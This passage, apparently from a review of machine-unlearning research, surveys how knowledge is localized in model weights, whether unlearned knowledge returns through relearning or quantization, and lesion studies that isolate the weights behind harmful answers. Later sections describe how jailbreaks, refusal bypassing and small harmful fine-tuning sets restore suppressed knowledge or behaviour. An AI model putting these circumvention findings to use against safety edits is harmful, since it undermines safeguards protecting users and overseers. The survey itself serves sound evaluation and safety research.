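The gradient for a value vector depends on its coefficient but not on the vector itself. Suppose two neurons have a coefficient of 1 and each adds 0.5 to an output, and learning a new sentence raises the first neuron's contribution to 1.5. Deleting the first neuron then removes 1.5 and deleting the second removes 0.5, so deletion shows which one learned more. But the gradients for their weights are equal, so unlearning by gradient descent would move both by the same amount, although only the first had learned anything.

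The same is true of a single weight in any weight matrix, because its gradient is the input it receives times the gradient at its output, and neither factor depends directly on what that weight learned. LACUNA's masks are random within every matrix, so the weights inside and outside them should have similar gradients, apart from indirect effects through the rest of the network. Choosing modules cannot help either, because every large module contains about the same share of planted weights. MemFlex and AlphaEdit could have scored above chance only within the modules they edited, and Boglioni and colleagues found no better precision there.

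Chang and colleagues set their methods an easier task. They planted whole value vectors and scored each neuron, either by deleting it or by using $\partial L/\partial m_i$, which contains the trained vector. So a planted neuron can stand out where a planted single weight doesn't.

The Fisher information is built from squared gradients for the weights. It can show that the forget set uses a weight strongly, but by this argument it should reveal almost nothing about which of the equally used weights learned the forget set. Multiplying the gradient by the weight, as SNIP does, also takes the weight's value into account. That may not be enough in LACUNA, where planting barely disturbed the weights. A classifier that Boglioni and colleagues trained to detect the disturbance scored 0.485, against 0.438 for guessing.

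The argument is only a prediction, because neither benchmark includes SSD or any other method that dampens weights by Fisher information. The results don't show whether SSD's ratio would select the planted weights, or whether shrinking the weights it selects would remove the personal data. Even if SSD selected exactly the planted weights, dampening them would not be safe in LACUNA, because the weights in the forget mask also learned from ordinary text. Setting 15% of the network close to zero would remove what they learned from that text as well. The models and masks are public, so researchers can test the prediction.

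### What came back after further training

Boglioni and colleagues also tried to recover the forgotten details. They trained the unlearned models to answer questions about other memorized people, who were in neither the forget set nor the retain set. They then asked the models about each of the 100 forgotten people 200 times and counted the people whose details leaked at least once.

On email addresses, models edited with AlphaEdit or MemFlex leaked a large part of the forget set. Models edited with SimNPO leaked less, and the oracle's leaked the least. MemFlex had matched the oracle's exact memorization of 1.6% on the larger model, so a low output score did not reliably show that the addresses were gone.

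The oracle lost its advantage on phone numbers and driver's license numbers, where SimNPO resisted the attack equally well with a precision barely above chance. MemFlex leaked no phone numbers on the larger model, an exception that Boglioni and colleagues don't explain. Overall, the larger model leaked much less than the smaller one, perhaps because it forgot more thoroughly or because this simple attack works less well on it.

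SimNPO and the oracle tended to leak details about the same people, and for driver's licenses the overlap was complete. Boglioni and colleagues suggest that some details are hard to unlearn, but each method leaked details about only a few people, so the overlap is weak evidence. Email addresses are more predictable than the other details, so a model with 200 attempts might instead guess some of them from a person's name. Running the attack on a model never trained on these people's details would show how many leaks are only guesses.

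The main weakness is the lack of a control mask. OracleGrad differs from SimNPO in its objective, in how many weights it trains and in which ones, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of location. Boglioni and colleagues don't report the test needed for that, which is the same GradDiff training on an equally large random mask outside the forget mask. They also don't report GradDiff without a mask, which would show how much of the oracle's success comes from the objective.

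A random mask would also rule out the possibility that the oracle leaks less because of which layers it edits. The recovery training follows the same procedure as the earlier question-answering training, which changes only the last two layers, and the oracle's masks exclude those layers. If SimNPO suppresses some answers by changing the last two layers, the recovery training can undo those changes directly, but it can't directly undo the oracle's edits. The oracle would then leak less with any mask in the earlier layers, whether or not those weights stored the personal data.

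### Why one oracle helped and the other did not

The two oracle experiments seem to contradict each other, mostly because the teams made different comparisons. Lee and colleagues found that training the vectors known to hold the forget set was no better than training other vectors, while Boglioni and colleagues conclude that precise targeting makes unlearning more robust.

Lee and colleagues changed only the location and measured forgetting and retention from the model's outputs. LACUNA has no such comparison, so its output scores don't refute theirs. Where the oracle forgot more or kept more general knowledge than SimNPO, the cause may have been GradDiff, the smaller number of trained weights, or the separation between the forget and retain masks.

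That separation probably gives LACUNA's oracle an advantage. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, all the weights had already been trained on the retained authors. The vectors then trained on the forget set therefore also held some of that knowledge, and editing them could damage it. Editing random vectors elsewhere carried a similar risk, so using the correct location did not protect the retained knowledge any better. In LACUNA, the text about the retained people never changed the weights in the forget mask. The oracle can still harm the retained answers indirectly, since every answer passes through the whole network, but it can't overwrite the weights trained on that text. Its advantage depends on knowing both locations and on their not overlapping, which ordinary training does not provide.

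The unit of storage also matters. Lee and colleagues' random condition left every vector that had learned the forget set unchanged. In LACUNA, individual planted weights sit next to unplanted ones in every matrix, and SimNPO could change both. Its precision near 0.5 means that it changed the planted weights about as much as the rest. The random condition is therefore the cleaner example of editing in the wrong place, but nobody has tried to reverse it.

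Location could matter most in such a recovery test. In the earlier two-weight example, lowering $w_2$ from −1 to −1.3 cancelled what $w_1$ had learned. If later training happens to push $w_2$ back toward −1, the model recovers the knowledge. If unlearning had returned $w_1$ to 2 instead, there would have been nothing to recover. Location could therefore determine whether the knowledge returns, even if it has no effect on the trade-off that Lee and colleagues measured.

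Even then, editing the right weights doesn't necessarily undo what they learned. With thousands of planted weights, an oracle can cancel the effect of one by changing another inside the same mask. Lee and colleagues note that training toward an output allows many settings of the correct vectors. Localization precision can't rule this out, because a weight can score highly just by changing a lot. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026), a later paper that cites both experiments, separates the questions in a similar way. It keeps the unlearning objective fixed and studies which weights to update and whether that choice should change later, treating evidence about storage as only one input.

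### Whether planted knowledge resembles ordinary knowledge

In all these tests, researchers chose where to put the knowledge, and ordinary training may arrange it differently. The best sign that the results carry over comes from Chang and colleagues, whose methods ranked in much the same order on planted sentences as on passages that the models had memorized on their own. But both tests concern text that a model repeats almost word for word. Chang and colleagues distinguish this from knowing a fact, which a model must be able to use in many different phrasings.

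LACUNA does present its details in varied text, but in an unusually large amount of it. Personal data and questions about them made up 3.4 billion of the 7.7 billion training tokens, which taught the details of 1,200 people. The models still memorized fewer details than models trained on the same data without masks, and with masks of 1% or 2%, neither model memorized enough to be usable. Training without a mask evidently uses more weights than a small mask allows, so the planted data are probably concentrated in fewer weights than ordinary knowledge is.

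The kind of text memorized also affects how well deletion works. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained small language models on simple children's stories and repeated 100 of them 128 times. For a second set of models, they attached random strings of tokens to the repeated stories. They then located and deleted the neurons responsible for the memorization, using either integrated gradients or a pruning method. Integrated gradients removed the random strings very effectively but was much less effective on the natural stories, and both methods damaged the model more when removing natural stories. The model had learned to repeat those stories while it was still learning to write stories in general, and the two abilities seem to share neurons. Ghosal and colleagues also prove, for a simplified network, that gradient descent doesn't converge to a solution that keeps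 memorized text separate from general features.

A driver's license number is more like a random string than a story. This may be why SimNPO resisted recovery as well as the oracle did on numerical details but not on email addresses, though nobody has tested the connection. Success on invented identifiers may also be weak evidence that a method can remove a novel or a body of scientific knowledge, because much of that content overlaps with what the model should keep.

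Planting may not even keep the knowledge separate from the rest of the network. In another experiment, Ghosal and colleagues updated one set of neurons only on repeated stories and the rest only on all other text. Removing the first set still harmed the model's performance on new stories, and the harm grew as training went on, because the other neurons had come to depend on the first set's output. LACUNA mixes the planted knowledge with the rest more thoroughly, because ordinary text trains the masked weights directly. Its masks record which weights the personal data changed, but recalling those data may also require many other weights, and much else in the model may depend on the masked ones.

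## Whether removed knowledge comes back

LACUNA's check on the weights works only for planted knowledge. For knowledge from ordinary training, researchers can still use recovery tests, which show whether removed answers return without being taught again.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal strictly. Take a fact that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning removes it, the edited weights should carry no trace of which answer was in the training data:

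$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0,$$

where $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U$ the unlearning procedure. The mutual information $I$ is zero when the edited weights give no clue to the answer. Nobody can compute this for a real model, so a recovery test can only look for violations. A recovered answer shows that the information was still there, but a failed attempt proves little, since another might succeed.

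Recovery can be misleading because a model may relearn something quickly from related knowledge that it was supposed to keep. A classifier that knows dogs and foxes needs few pictures to learn wolves, even if it has never seen one. Dorna and colleagues therefore gave the retrained model the same extra training for comparison. In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) tried to restore a forgotten class by adjusting only the output layer of an image classifier, without real images. Several unlearning methods left the class substantially recoverable, but only some left it more recoverable than retraining did.

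A failed attempt to recover removed knowledge can also be misleading. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that some training settings recovered nothing from any model, and others ruined every model. Low recovery is therefore evidence for a removal method only if the same settings restore knowledge in some other edited model.

### Training on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger split the forget set to avoid re-teaching the facts they test. They make the model unlearn the whole set, retrain it on four-fifths of the facts, and test it on the remaining fifth. They choose facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. Retraining on some of them may undo a general suppression of such answers, but it can't supply the year of an event that isn't in the retraining data.

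The test used a Llama model with 8 billion weights and three sets of facts from its original training: the years in which historical events happened, exam questions from MMLU, and WMDP questions with the overlapping ones removed. The unlearning methods were GradDiff, RMU and training on wrong answers, each tuned so that it lowered accuracy on the knowledge meant to be kept by at most 5%. The recovery rate is the edited model's accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. It was at least 88% for every method on all three sets.

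The recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge returns, because guessing already scores 25%. If the original model scores 80%, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of about 70%, or 83% of the original's margin over guessing, which is still most of the knowledge. Even when RMU was strong enough to cut retain accuracy to 25%, retraining brought accuracy on the forgotten years back to a high level.

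A fourth set consisted of randomly generated birthdays, which Deeb and Roger had to teach the model first. This set can be used to check how much training on some facts teaches the model the others. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy on the held-out ones after training on the rest. The recovery rate for the birthdays was below 35% for GradDiff and for training on wrong answers, though it stayed high for RMU. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge added by fine-tuning is more superficial and easier to remove. They tested only one such set, but if they are right, benchmarks like TOFU, which also teach the material first, make unlearning look more durable than it would be for knowledge from the original training.

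Deeb and Roger also ran an experiment close to the reversal test missing from Lee and colleagues' work with planted knowledge. They trained the first half of the layers on the birthdays, froze those layers, and then trained only the second half to unlearn some of the birthdays. Accuracy fell to 35% on the forgotten birthdays and stayed at 82% on the others. Retraining on some of the forgotten birthdays quickly raised accuracy on the rest to 83%. An edit outside the layers that learned the facts can therefore look successful and still be reversible. The experiment didn't include a matching edit to the first half, so it doesn't show that an edit there would have been harder to reverse.

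Later work on RMU-style methods supports this. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that a small number of examples from the forget set, or closely related to it, fully restored the forgotten knowledge, while unrelated examples did not. Training on one WMDP subject also restored knowledge of another, which is hard to explain as re-teaching. *Distance Is Not Enough* likewise recovered far less knowledge with substitute examples than with the forgotten ones. Tests that avoid the forget set are therefore easier to interpret but less sensitive. LACUNA's leakage test is also less sensitive for this reason, because it trained on other people's details.

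Deeb and Roger's test can't cover a skill such as programming, which doesn't divide into independent facts. It could also miss facts that an edit hid in different parts of the network, because training on some might not reveal the others.

### Recovery after dampening

Most of these tests examine gradient-based unlearning, but *UnAct* retrains classifiers edited with SSD. The retraining uses images of the forgotten class, so the comparison with a network that never saw the class is essential. The table gives accuracy on the forgotten class after ten training steps, averaged over five classes. Each step used 5 or 25 images of the class, mixed with retained images so that the network couldn't score well by giving the same answer every time.

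| Data set | SSD, 5 images | Retrained, 5 images | SSD, 25 images | Retrained, 25 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 68.1% | 0% | 87.4% | 0% |
| CIFAR-20 | 41.3% | 0% | 52.2% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40.2% | 1.2% | 52.2% | 6.6% |

SSD had reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero in every case, but it evidently left in place much of what the original network knew about that class. Knowledge learned from other classes can't explain the difference between the SSD and retrained networks, since the retrained network had learned from those classes too. The networks all come from one training seed, which is a limitation because the method's results vary so much between networks, but the gaps are large.

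Simple classifiers could also separate the forgotten class almost perfectly using the edited network's last hidden layer. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) similarly reports that images of the forgotten class still cluster together after other unlearning methods. This is weaker evidence than the relearning result, since retrained networks may show the same pattern.

*UnAct* includes a second result that looks like recovery but may not be. Over five successive requests for SSD to remove a CIFAR-10 class, average accuracy on the classes requested so far went from 0% to 47.7%, 63.3%, 71.0% and 76.1%. These almost exactly match the averages expected if one class stayed forgotten and the network recognized the others 95% of the time. The earlier classes may have returned, or every request after the first may have failed.

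For language models, the evidence on dampening is thinner, and Sondej gives few details of the deletions that didn't survive retraining.

### How rounding can undo an edit

Quantization involves no training, so it can't re-teach anything. It rounds each weight to one of a small number of levels. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, describe the simplest version, which rounds a group of weights to multiples of a step $\Delta$:

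$$Q(w)=\Delta\cdot\text{Round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}},$$

where $N$ is the number of bits. If the largest weight in the group is 0.8, four bits give a step of 0.8/8, or 0.1. Here is what happens to three edits:

| Original weight | Edited weight | Original after rounding | Edited after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.32 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
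| 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the edit disappears because both values round to 0.3. With eight bits, the step is 0.00625, so the two values round to about 0.319 and 0.288, and most of the edit survives. An edit that sets the same weight to zero survives even at four bits. In the last row, however, deleting the weight makes no difference to the compressed model, because rounding would have set it to zero anyway.

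A small change can also move a weight across the boundary between two rounding levels. If the weights are spread evenly, a change of 0.03 does this about three times in ten, and the rounded weight then moves by 0.1. Rounding therefore undoes most small changes and enlarges the rest.

Zhang and colleagues tested gradient ascent and NPO on news articles and the Harry Potter novels. The methods that also protected the retain set left 21% of the unwanted knowledge on average, and four-bit quantization raised this to 83%. Eight-bit quantization changed little. The next table shows one case, NPO with retain training on the novels. The score measures how closely the model's continuation of a passage matches the book, from 0 to 100.

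| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| NPO with retain training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |

Compression did not make the retrained model reproduce the books, so the text from the compressed unlearned model must have come from what that model still stored. On the news articles, compression also raised the same method's score on retained knowledge from 38.6 to 48.2, the same as the compressed original's. Compression had apparently reversed the method's damage to retained knowledge as well as the forgetting.

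According to Zhang and colleagues, the knowledge comes back because unlearning uses small training steps and a retain loss to protect the model, and both keep the weights close to their old values. Their remedy is to take larger steps but train only the modules with the largest forget-set gradients. With NPO on the novels, the four-bit score fell from 66.0 to 0, while knowledge of the retained material, measured before compression, fell from 57.0 to 46.1. With gradient ascent plus retain training, a truthfulness score fell from 35.1 to 0.2. The comparison changes both the step size and the choice of modules, so it doesn't show that the gradients picked the right modules.

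Neither this study nor the next one tests SSD or neuron pruning, but the arithmetic suggests that their edits should often survive compression. SSD at its usual settings removes over 90% of each selected weight. In the example above, a weight reduced from 0.40 to 0.033 would round to 0 instead of 0.4. Edits to weights that already round to zero would have no effect in the compressed model. Even if an edit survived compression, that wouldn't prove the knowledge was removed, given how quickly SSD's classifiers relearned.

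### Making edits large enough to survive

The Fisher information helps explain why durable edits are difficult. Suppose an edit changes $n$ weights by the same amount $\delta$, and their average Fisher information on the retain set is $\bar F$. Near a minimum, and ignoring interactions, the retain loss rises by about $\tfrac12 n\bar F\delta^2$. To keep this rise below $\varepsilon$, the change must satisfy

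$$|\delta|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon}{n\bar F}}.$$

Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, apply this bound to a Llama model with 8 billion weights, allowing a rise of 0.02 and taking $\bar F$ to be about 1. If the edit covers all the weights, each can change by only 0.0000022. The narrowest rounding interval in the feed-forward layers is 0.00084, about 380 times that size. An edit to fewer weights can change each one more, but by this estimate it would have to cover less than 0.001% of the model to reach that width.

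Their method, MANSU, first finds the feed-forward layers that contribute most to the forget-set answers. It then applies gradient ascent to those layers, skipping the 1% of weights with the highest Fisher information on the retain set. Finally, it enlarges any change smaller than the narrowest rounding interval to the width of that interval. Sadhu and colleagues say this guarantees that the changes survive rounding, but the four-bit format they use has wider intervals for larger weights, where a change of that size may still be lost.

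The table shows accuracy on WMDP biology questions before and after compression, along with general knowledge.

| Method | Full precision | 4 bits | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.3% | – | 60.3% |
| Gradient ascent, all layers | 26.0% | 31.0% | 23.5% |
| Gradient ascent, three layers | 54.7% | 57.3% | 48.3% |
| NPO | 44.3% | 42.3% | 56.3% |
| SimNPO | 25.0% | 25.0% | 29.5% |
| MANSU | 43.0% | 39.0% | 57.3% |

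MANSU's accuracy fell by four points under compression instead of rising, and it fell at least slightly in all eight combinations of model and benchmark in the main comparison. But Sadhu and colleagues don't report the original model's accuracy after compression. Compression usually lowers accuracy somewhat, so part of the drop may be unrelated to unlearning. NPO did nearly as well on this test, and compression restored only five points of accuracy after gradient ascent, far less than Zhang and colleagues measured on text from books and news. On a Qwen model of similar size, MANSU preserved general knowledge well but removed little, with accuracy on the biology questions falling only from 80.3% to 61.7%.

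As a control, Sadhu and colleagues changed the same number of weights in randomly chosen layers. Accuracy on the biology questions fell only to 50.0%, compared with 43.0% for the layers they had selected, and MMLU dropped to 47.0%. This supports their choice of layers, but they made only one random draw. A version without the final enlargement scored only 47.1% on MMLU, although leaving out that step should keep the model closer to the original, so something else may have differed between the runs.

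### Inspecting the weights directly

Hong and colleagues look for the knowledge directly in the weights, without the recovery step. Their benchmark, ConceptVectors, covers 285 concepts in two models with 7 billion weights each. For each concept, they found a value vector in a feed-forward layer that raises the probability of related tokens. One vector promotes "Harry", "wand" and the beginnings of "Hogwarts" and "Hermione". They kept a vector only if adding noise to it changed the model's answers about its concept and left answers about other concepts similar.

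The first version of *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2024) compares unlearning methods with Needle, which adds noise to the concept's vector and then applies gradient ascent to that vector alone. The table gives the results for the Llama model. Token overlap compares the 200 tokens that the vector promotes most before and after the edit, and the other columns measure how closely the new answers match the original ones. In every column, a score of 1 means no change.

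| Method | Token overlap | Answers about the concept | Answers about other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.988 | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| NPO | 0.985 | 0.186 | 0.262 |
| Needle | 0.022 | 0.462 | 0.534 |

GradDiff and NPO changed the answers drastically but left the vectors almost untouched, which is consistent with the tiny weight changes that explain the quantization failure. Overlap was nearly as high in the second model, at 0.96 to 0.97. Needle edited less than 0.001% of the weights, but it destroyed what the vector encoded and changed answers about the concept by half or more. Adding noise to a randomly chosen concept vector hardly changed those answers. So the vector matters, but the rest of the model evidently holds part of the knowledge.

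It is less clear how selective Needle is. Answers about other concepts changed almost as much as answers about the target concept. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that damaging random vectors did almost no harm, unless the extra gradient ascent caused the wider damage. The benchmark also favours Needle, because Hong and colleagues chose concepts for which damaging one vector has a strong effect. They describe Needle's performance as an upper bound.

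They then used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, to test whether the intact vectors still mattered. Across ten concepts, GradDiff lowered the vectors' average activation from 2.50 to 2.14, and two jailbreak prompts raised it to about 3.1. The same prompts raised it by a similar amount in the original model, so they strengthen the concept in general rather than specifically reversing the unlearning. But jailbreaks can only use a vector that is still there, and after Needle they recovered almost nothing about the targets, at settings that kept answers about other concepts fairly close to the originals.

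ConceptVectors needs a readable vector for each concept. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, instead measure how an edit changes the importance scores of the whole model. They compute the empirical Fisher $\hat F$ for every weight in the attention and feed-forward matrices before and after unlearning, and report the relative change on a set of texts $C$:

$$\Delta_{\text{Fisher}}(C)=\frac{\lVert \hat F(C;\theta)-\hat F(C;\theta')\rVert}{\lVert \hat F(C;\theta)\rVert}.$$

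A second measure does the same with the diagonal second derivatives. Both measures are applied to the forget set, to related material that the model should keep, and to general text.

Edited models fall into four classes according to their Fisher changes. A "no-op" edit causes little change on any of the texts. A "globally destructive" edit causes about as much change on general text as on the targeted subject. Of the remaining edits, those that cause more change on the forget set than on related material are "partially localized", and the rest are "collateral dominant". On WMDP with an 8-billion-weight Llama model, only RMU was partially localized, with changes of 7.1% on the forget set and 6.0% on related material, a difference within the margin of error. NPO caused twice as much change on related material (12.2%) as on the forget set (6.1%). GradDiff and a method built on FILA were globally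 destructive. A method's class also depends on the model. RMU was a no-op on a Qwen model with 32 billion weights.

A model can show a large Fisher change on the forget set and still have the knowledge, as Ataee and Triantafillou stress. The empirical Fisher depends on the model's current errors, so it can change when an edit only suppresses an answer. When the researchers retrained the edited models, the RMU model regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on the forget set. The other models with large Fisher changes on the forget set and small ones on general text regained between 6 and 30 points. Among the models that had not collapsed, those with larger Fisher changes on the forget set tended to recover more. The destructively edited models regained at most about one point, but they had also lost much of their general ability, so their resistance to relearning is not evidence of clean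 removal.

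## Removing weights to study a behaviour

An edit that fails to remove knowledge can still help explain how a model works. Neurologists learn about the brain by comparing the abilities a patient loses after an injury, or lesion, with those that remain. Researchers can lesion a network by deleting weights. They can choose which weights to delete, repeat the deletion exactly and compare the result with an undamaged copy.

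### What a lesion can show

If deleting some weights makes a model lose an ability, that alone is weak evidence that the ability depends on those weights in particular, because serious damage anywhere can impair almost everything. The abilities that remain matter just as much. Suppose that deleting one group of weights stops a model from writing computer code but not from writing poems. This suggests that code and poetry depend on partly different weights. But any damage might affect code first, because a small mistake, such as a misplaced bracket, is more likely to ruin a program than a poem.

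A double dissociation rules out the possibility that code is merely more fragile than poetry. It requires two lesions with opposite results: deleting one group of weights impairs code and spares poetry, and deleting a second group impairs poetry and spares code. If code were merely more fragile, deleting the second group would have impaired it too.

Even then, the lesions show only that each group is necessary, not that it is sufficient. Writing code surely takes many other weights, including some that poetry also needs. To show that group A is sufficient, researchers would have to keep it and remove the rest, or transplant it into a model that can't write code. A lesion can also miss weights that contribute. If two parts of a network can each produce an answer alone, deleting either one doesn't change the answer, even though the network normally uses both.

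### How B-TAP chooses weights

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, use lesions to ask whether writing harmful content depends on its own set of weights. Their method, Behavior-Targeted Attribution and Pruning (B-TAP), starts from SNIP's weight times gradient. It gives each weight a signed score on the target behaviour and an unsigned score on benign text:

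$$T_i=\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}\left[-w_i\,g_i\right],\qquad P_i=\mathbb{E}_{\text{benign}}\left[\,|w_i\,g_i|\,\right],$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss on a response. A high $T_i$ means that the weight supports the behaviour, because deleting it should raise the loss on the target responses.

Suppose two weights of 0.5 have gradients of −0.2 and 0.2 on the target responses. Their signed scores are 0.1 and −0.1, so deleting the first should weaken the behaviour and deleting the second should strengthen it. An unsigned score would rank them equally, and deleting both would leave the behaviour unchanged to first order. On benign text, the size of the disturbance matters more than its sign. If a weight of 0.5 has a gradient of 0.2 on one benign example and −0.2 on another, its average signed score is zero, although deleting it would disturb both examples. Its average unsigned score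 is 0.1, which reflects both disturbances.

B-TAP then takes the weights with the highest target scores, drops those that are also near the top of the benign ranking, and sets the rest to zero:

$$S=\text{Top}_q(T)\setminus\text{Top}_p(P).$$

This set difference keeps any weight that is high enough in the benign ranking, however much the target behaviour depends on it, whereas SSD's ratio weighs the two scores against each other. In the three main models, the protected share $p$ was at least ten times the candidate share $q$.

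The target data were 412 harmful requests, with answers from a copy of the same model that no longer refused. The benign data were 412 ordinary instructions and responses. Orgad and colleagues chose the $p$ and $q$ that gave the best accuracy on trivia questions among settings that nearly eliminated harmful answers on a validation set. They found that the scores worked much better on plain text than on text containing the markers that normally structure a chat. They suspect the markers cause the score to pick out weights that process the chat format.

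### What the deletion removed

The main tests used a Llama model with 8 billion weights and Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion. The researchers deleted between about 0.0005% and 0.001% of the weights. In the Llama model, 0.0005% is about 40,000 weights. They then tried several standard ways of getting around the models' refusals, and scored the answers from 0 to 1 for how willing and specific they were.

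In one such test, the average score fell from 0.55 to 0.04 for the Llama model and from 0.17 to 0.00 for the smaller Qwen model. In five other kinds of test, scores fell by between 32% and more than 99%. The effect was weaker in the hardest test, which combined two ways of bypassing refusals and used a separate set of requests. The Llama model's score fell only from 0.67 to 0.35, and the larger Qwen model still scored 0.46 after the deletion. The models kept most of their other abilities, with small losses. Accuracy on trivia fell by four points in the Llama model and the smaller Qwen model, and average accuracy on a set of language and reasoning tests fell by four or five points.

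Orgad and colleagues ran a random control, which most studies of SSD lack. They deleted an equal number of random weights from the same matrices, with the same distribution of sizes. Over three draws, neither the harmful answers nor the general abilities changed noticeably. The effect therefore depends on which weights they deleted, not on the number, size or layers of those weights.

Another control kept the top-ranked weights and deleted the next ones in the ranking. This also reduced harmful answers, but less than deleting the top-ranked ones did, and the gap was wider in harder tests and in the Qwen models. The ranking is therefore informative, but it has no sharp boundary between weights that support harmful answers and weights that don't. Deleting 0.0005% of the weights can disrupt the behaviour, but the model may use many more to produce it.

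The selected weights are also scattered across layers. Orgad and colleagues looked for a block of consecutive layers in which deleting the selected weights would have as much effect as deleting them everywhere. In the Llama model, the block had to include half of the layers, and in the Qwen models, even half was not enough. For refusal, the same kind of search found that a few consecutive layers were enough in every model. So a behaviour can depend critically on very few weights even when they are spread across much of the network.

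### Transfer to other harms and to harmless questions

The harmful requests fall into categories such as malware, hate speech and physical harm. If each category had its own weights, removing the weights selected using malware requests should not affect how the model responds to hate speech requests. Orgad and colleagues selected weights using requests from one category and tested the effect on another, after excluding from the first any request that belonged to both. For example, a request for malware that steals personal data belongs to both malware and privacy violation, so they left it out when testing transfer between those two.

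Deleting the weights selected for any one category of harmful request substantially reduced harmful answers in all the others. The sets selected for these categories shared almost no weights with a set selected for trivia, but overlapped more with one another. This is good evidence that the model relies on shared weights for very different harmful requests.

It is less clear which shared feature of the requests the model responds to. Orgad and colleagues describe a unified mechanism for harmfulness, but removing the weights also affected harmless questions about personal finance, a subject on which models learn to refuse some requests. The table shows the percentage of harmless questions that received each kind of response.

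| Model | Long answer, before | Long answer, after | Refusal, before | Refusal, after | Apology, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 86.4 | 12.1 | 2.3 | 70.1 | 0 |
| Qwen, 14B | 98.7 | 93.3 | 0 | 1.4 | 73.0 |
| Qwen, 32B | 98.8 | 89.7 | 0 | 0.5 | 45.9 |

The Llama model mostly stopped answering, while the Qwen models usually apologized and then answered anyway. None of the standard benchmarks had revealed this damage, because they contain few questions close to the subjects that models refuse. The weights may therefore be involved in answering questions on sensitive subjects in general, with harmful answers affected most.

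### Writing, refusing and explaining

A lesion that only made a model refuse more often would also lower the harmfulness score. To rule this out, Orgad and colleagues tested for a double dissociation between writing harmful answers and refusing. The models refused at least as often as before after the weights for harmful answers were deleted. Deleting weights selected for refusal largely stopped the models from refusing, but they could still write harmful answers. The two sets shared almost no weights. Even in tests that bypassed refusal, deleting the weights for harmful answers removed much of the models' ability to write them, so increased refusal cannot fully explain the lower score.

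The researchers also asked the models to explain why a request was harmful and to distinguish harmful from harmless requests. In ordinary use, the edited models refused nearly every request for an explanation. When the researchers bypassed these refusals, the models still had much of their ability to explain. Explanation scores fell from 4.6 to 4.2 out of 5 in the Llama model and from 5.0 to 3.9 in the smaller Qwen model. The Llama model still recognized harmful requests, but it labelled 32% of harmless ones as harmful, up from 2%.

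Orgad and colleagues conclude that a model can lose the ability to produce harmful content but still understand it. They relate this to the distinction between knowing how and knowing that, which Cohen and Squire drew in 1980 from people with amnesia who could still learn a skill. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the evidence on refusal. When the researchers deleted the weights selected for explanation in the Qwen model, its explanations scored 3.7, barely lower than the 3.9 they scored after the researchers deleted the weights selected for harmful answers. In the Llama model, deleting the explanation weights also made its answers to harmful requests mostly incoherent, so the two abilities weren't separable in both directions. The researchers also found no way to remove the Llama model's ability to detect harmful requests without ruining its answers to trivia questions.

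The knowledge behind the harmful answers also survived. When Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned the edited models on a small set of harmful examples, the models regained much of the lost behaviour. Such a small set can't teach everything the models then wrote about, so most of the information must have remained in the weights. However, the behaviour did not fully return. A judge model rated how useful each answer would be to someone with bad intentions, on a scale of 1 to 10. After the same fine-tuning, the median score was 9 for the unedited versions of all three models, while the edited versions gave more answers that scored between 1 and 4, often because they had the form of a harmful answer without usable details.

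### Why factual knowledge did not separate

Orgad and colleagues applied the same procedure to factual knowledge to test whether B-TAP could isolate any ability. If it could, its success with harmful answers would reveal little about how models organize them. They collected each model's answers to 1,000 trivia questions, computed the signed scores, protected the weights that mattered for benign text, and tried a range of settings for $p$ and $q$. At each setting, they measured trivia accuracy and the harmfulness score.

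When the lesions targeted facts, the harmfulness score fell roughly in proportion to factual accuracy in all three models, as the curves in the appendix show. No setting removed facts and left harmful answers alone. When the lesions targeted harmful answers instead, most of those answers disappeared before trivia accuracy had fallen much.

In lesion terms, this is a one-way dissociation. Removing weights can impair harmful answers without impairing factual recall, but removing the weights needed for recall impairs both. This would happen if harmful answers needed factual recall plus something else. The scoring method makes this likely, because an answer must contain specific, relevant information to score high for harmfulness. A model that had forgotten its facts would score low even if everything else needed for harmful answers were intact.

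The benign data may also have made facts harder to isolate. Ordinary instructions often require factual answers, so the protected set probably included many of the weights that factual recall depends on most. A benign set without factual content might give a different result. The target also covered facts on unrelated subjects, so the result doesn't show whether the weights for a single fact could be separated.

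Still, this control matters more to unlearning than the success with harmful answers does. Unlearning usually aims to remove knowledge, and here selecting weights by importance score failed to do that selectively, even with the weights for other abilities protected. An early version of the paper presented the contrast as proof of a structural difference between harmfulness and other abilities. A later version adds that other abilities may also be separable, and that the control shows only that B-TAP doesn't separate everything.

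### Models before and after safety training

Orgad and colleagues suspect that alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, creates the separation. They repeated the experiment on base models, which have not had this training, and on later versions of the same models. The table shows the largest reduction in the harmfulness score achieved while trivia accuracy fell by at most five points. Both columns come from tests that try to get around refusals. For the last column, the researchers had also disabled refusals.

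| Model | Training stage | Reduction | Reduction, refusals disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
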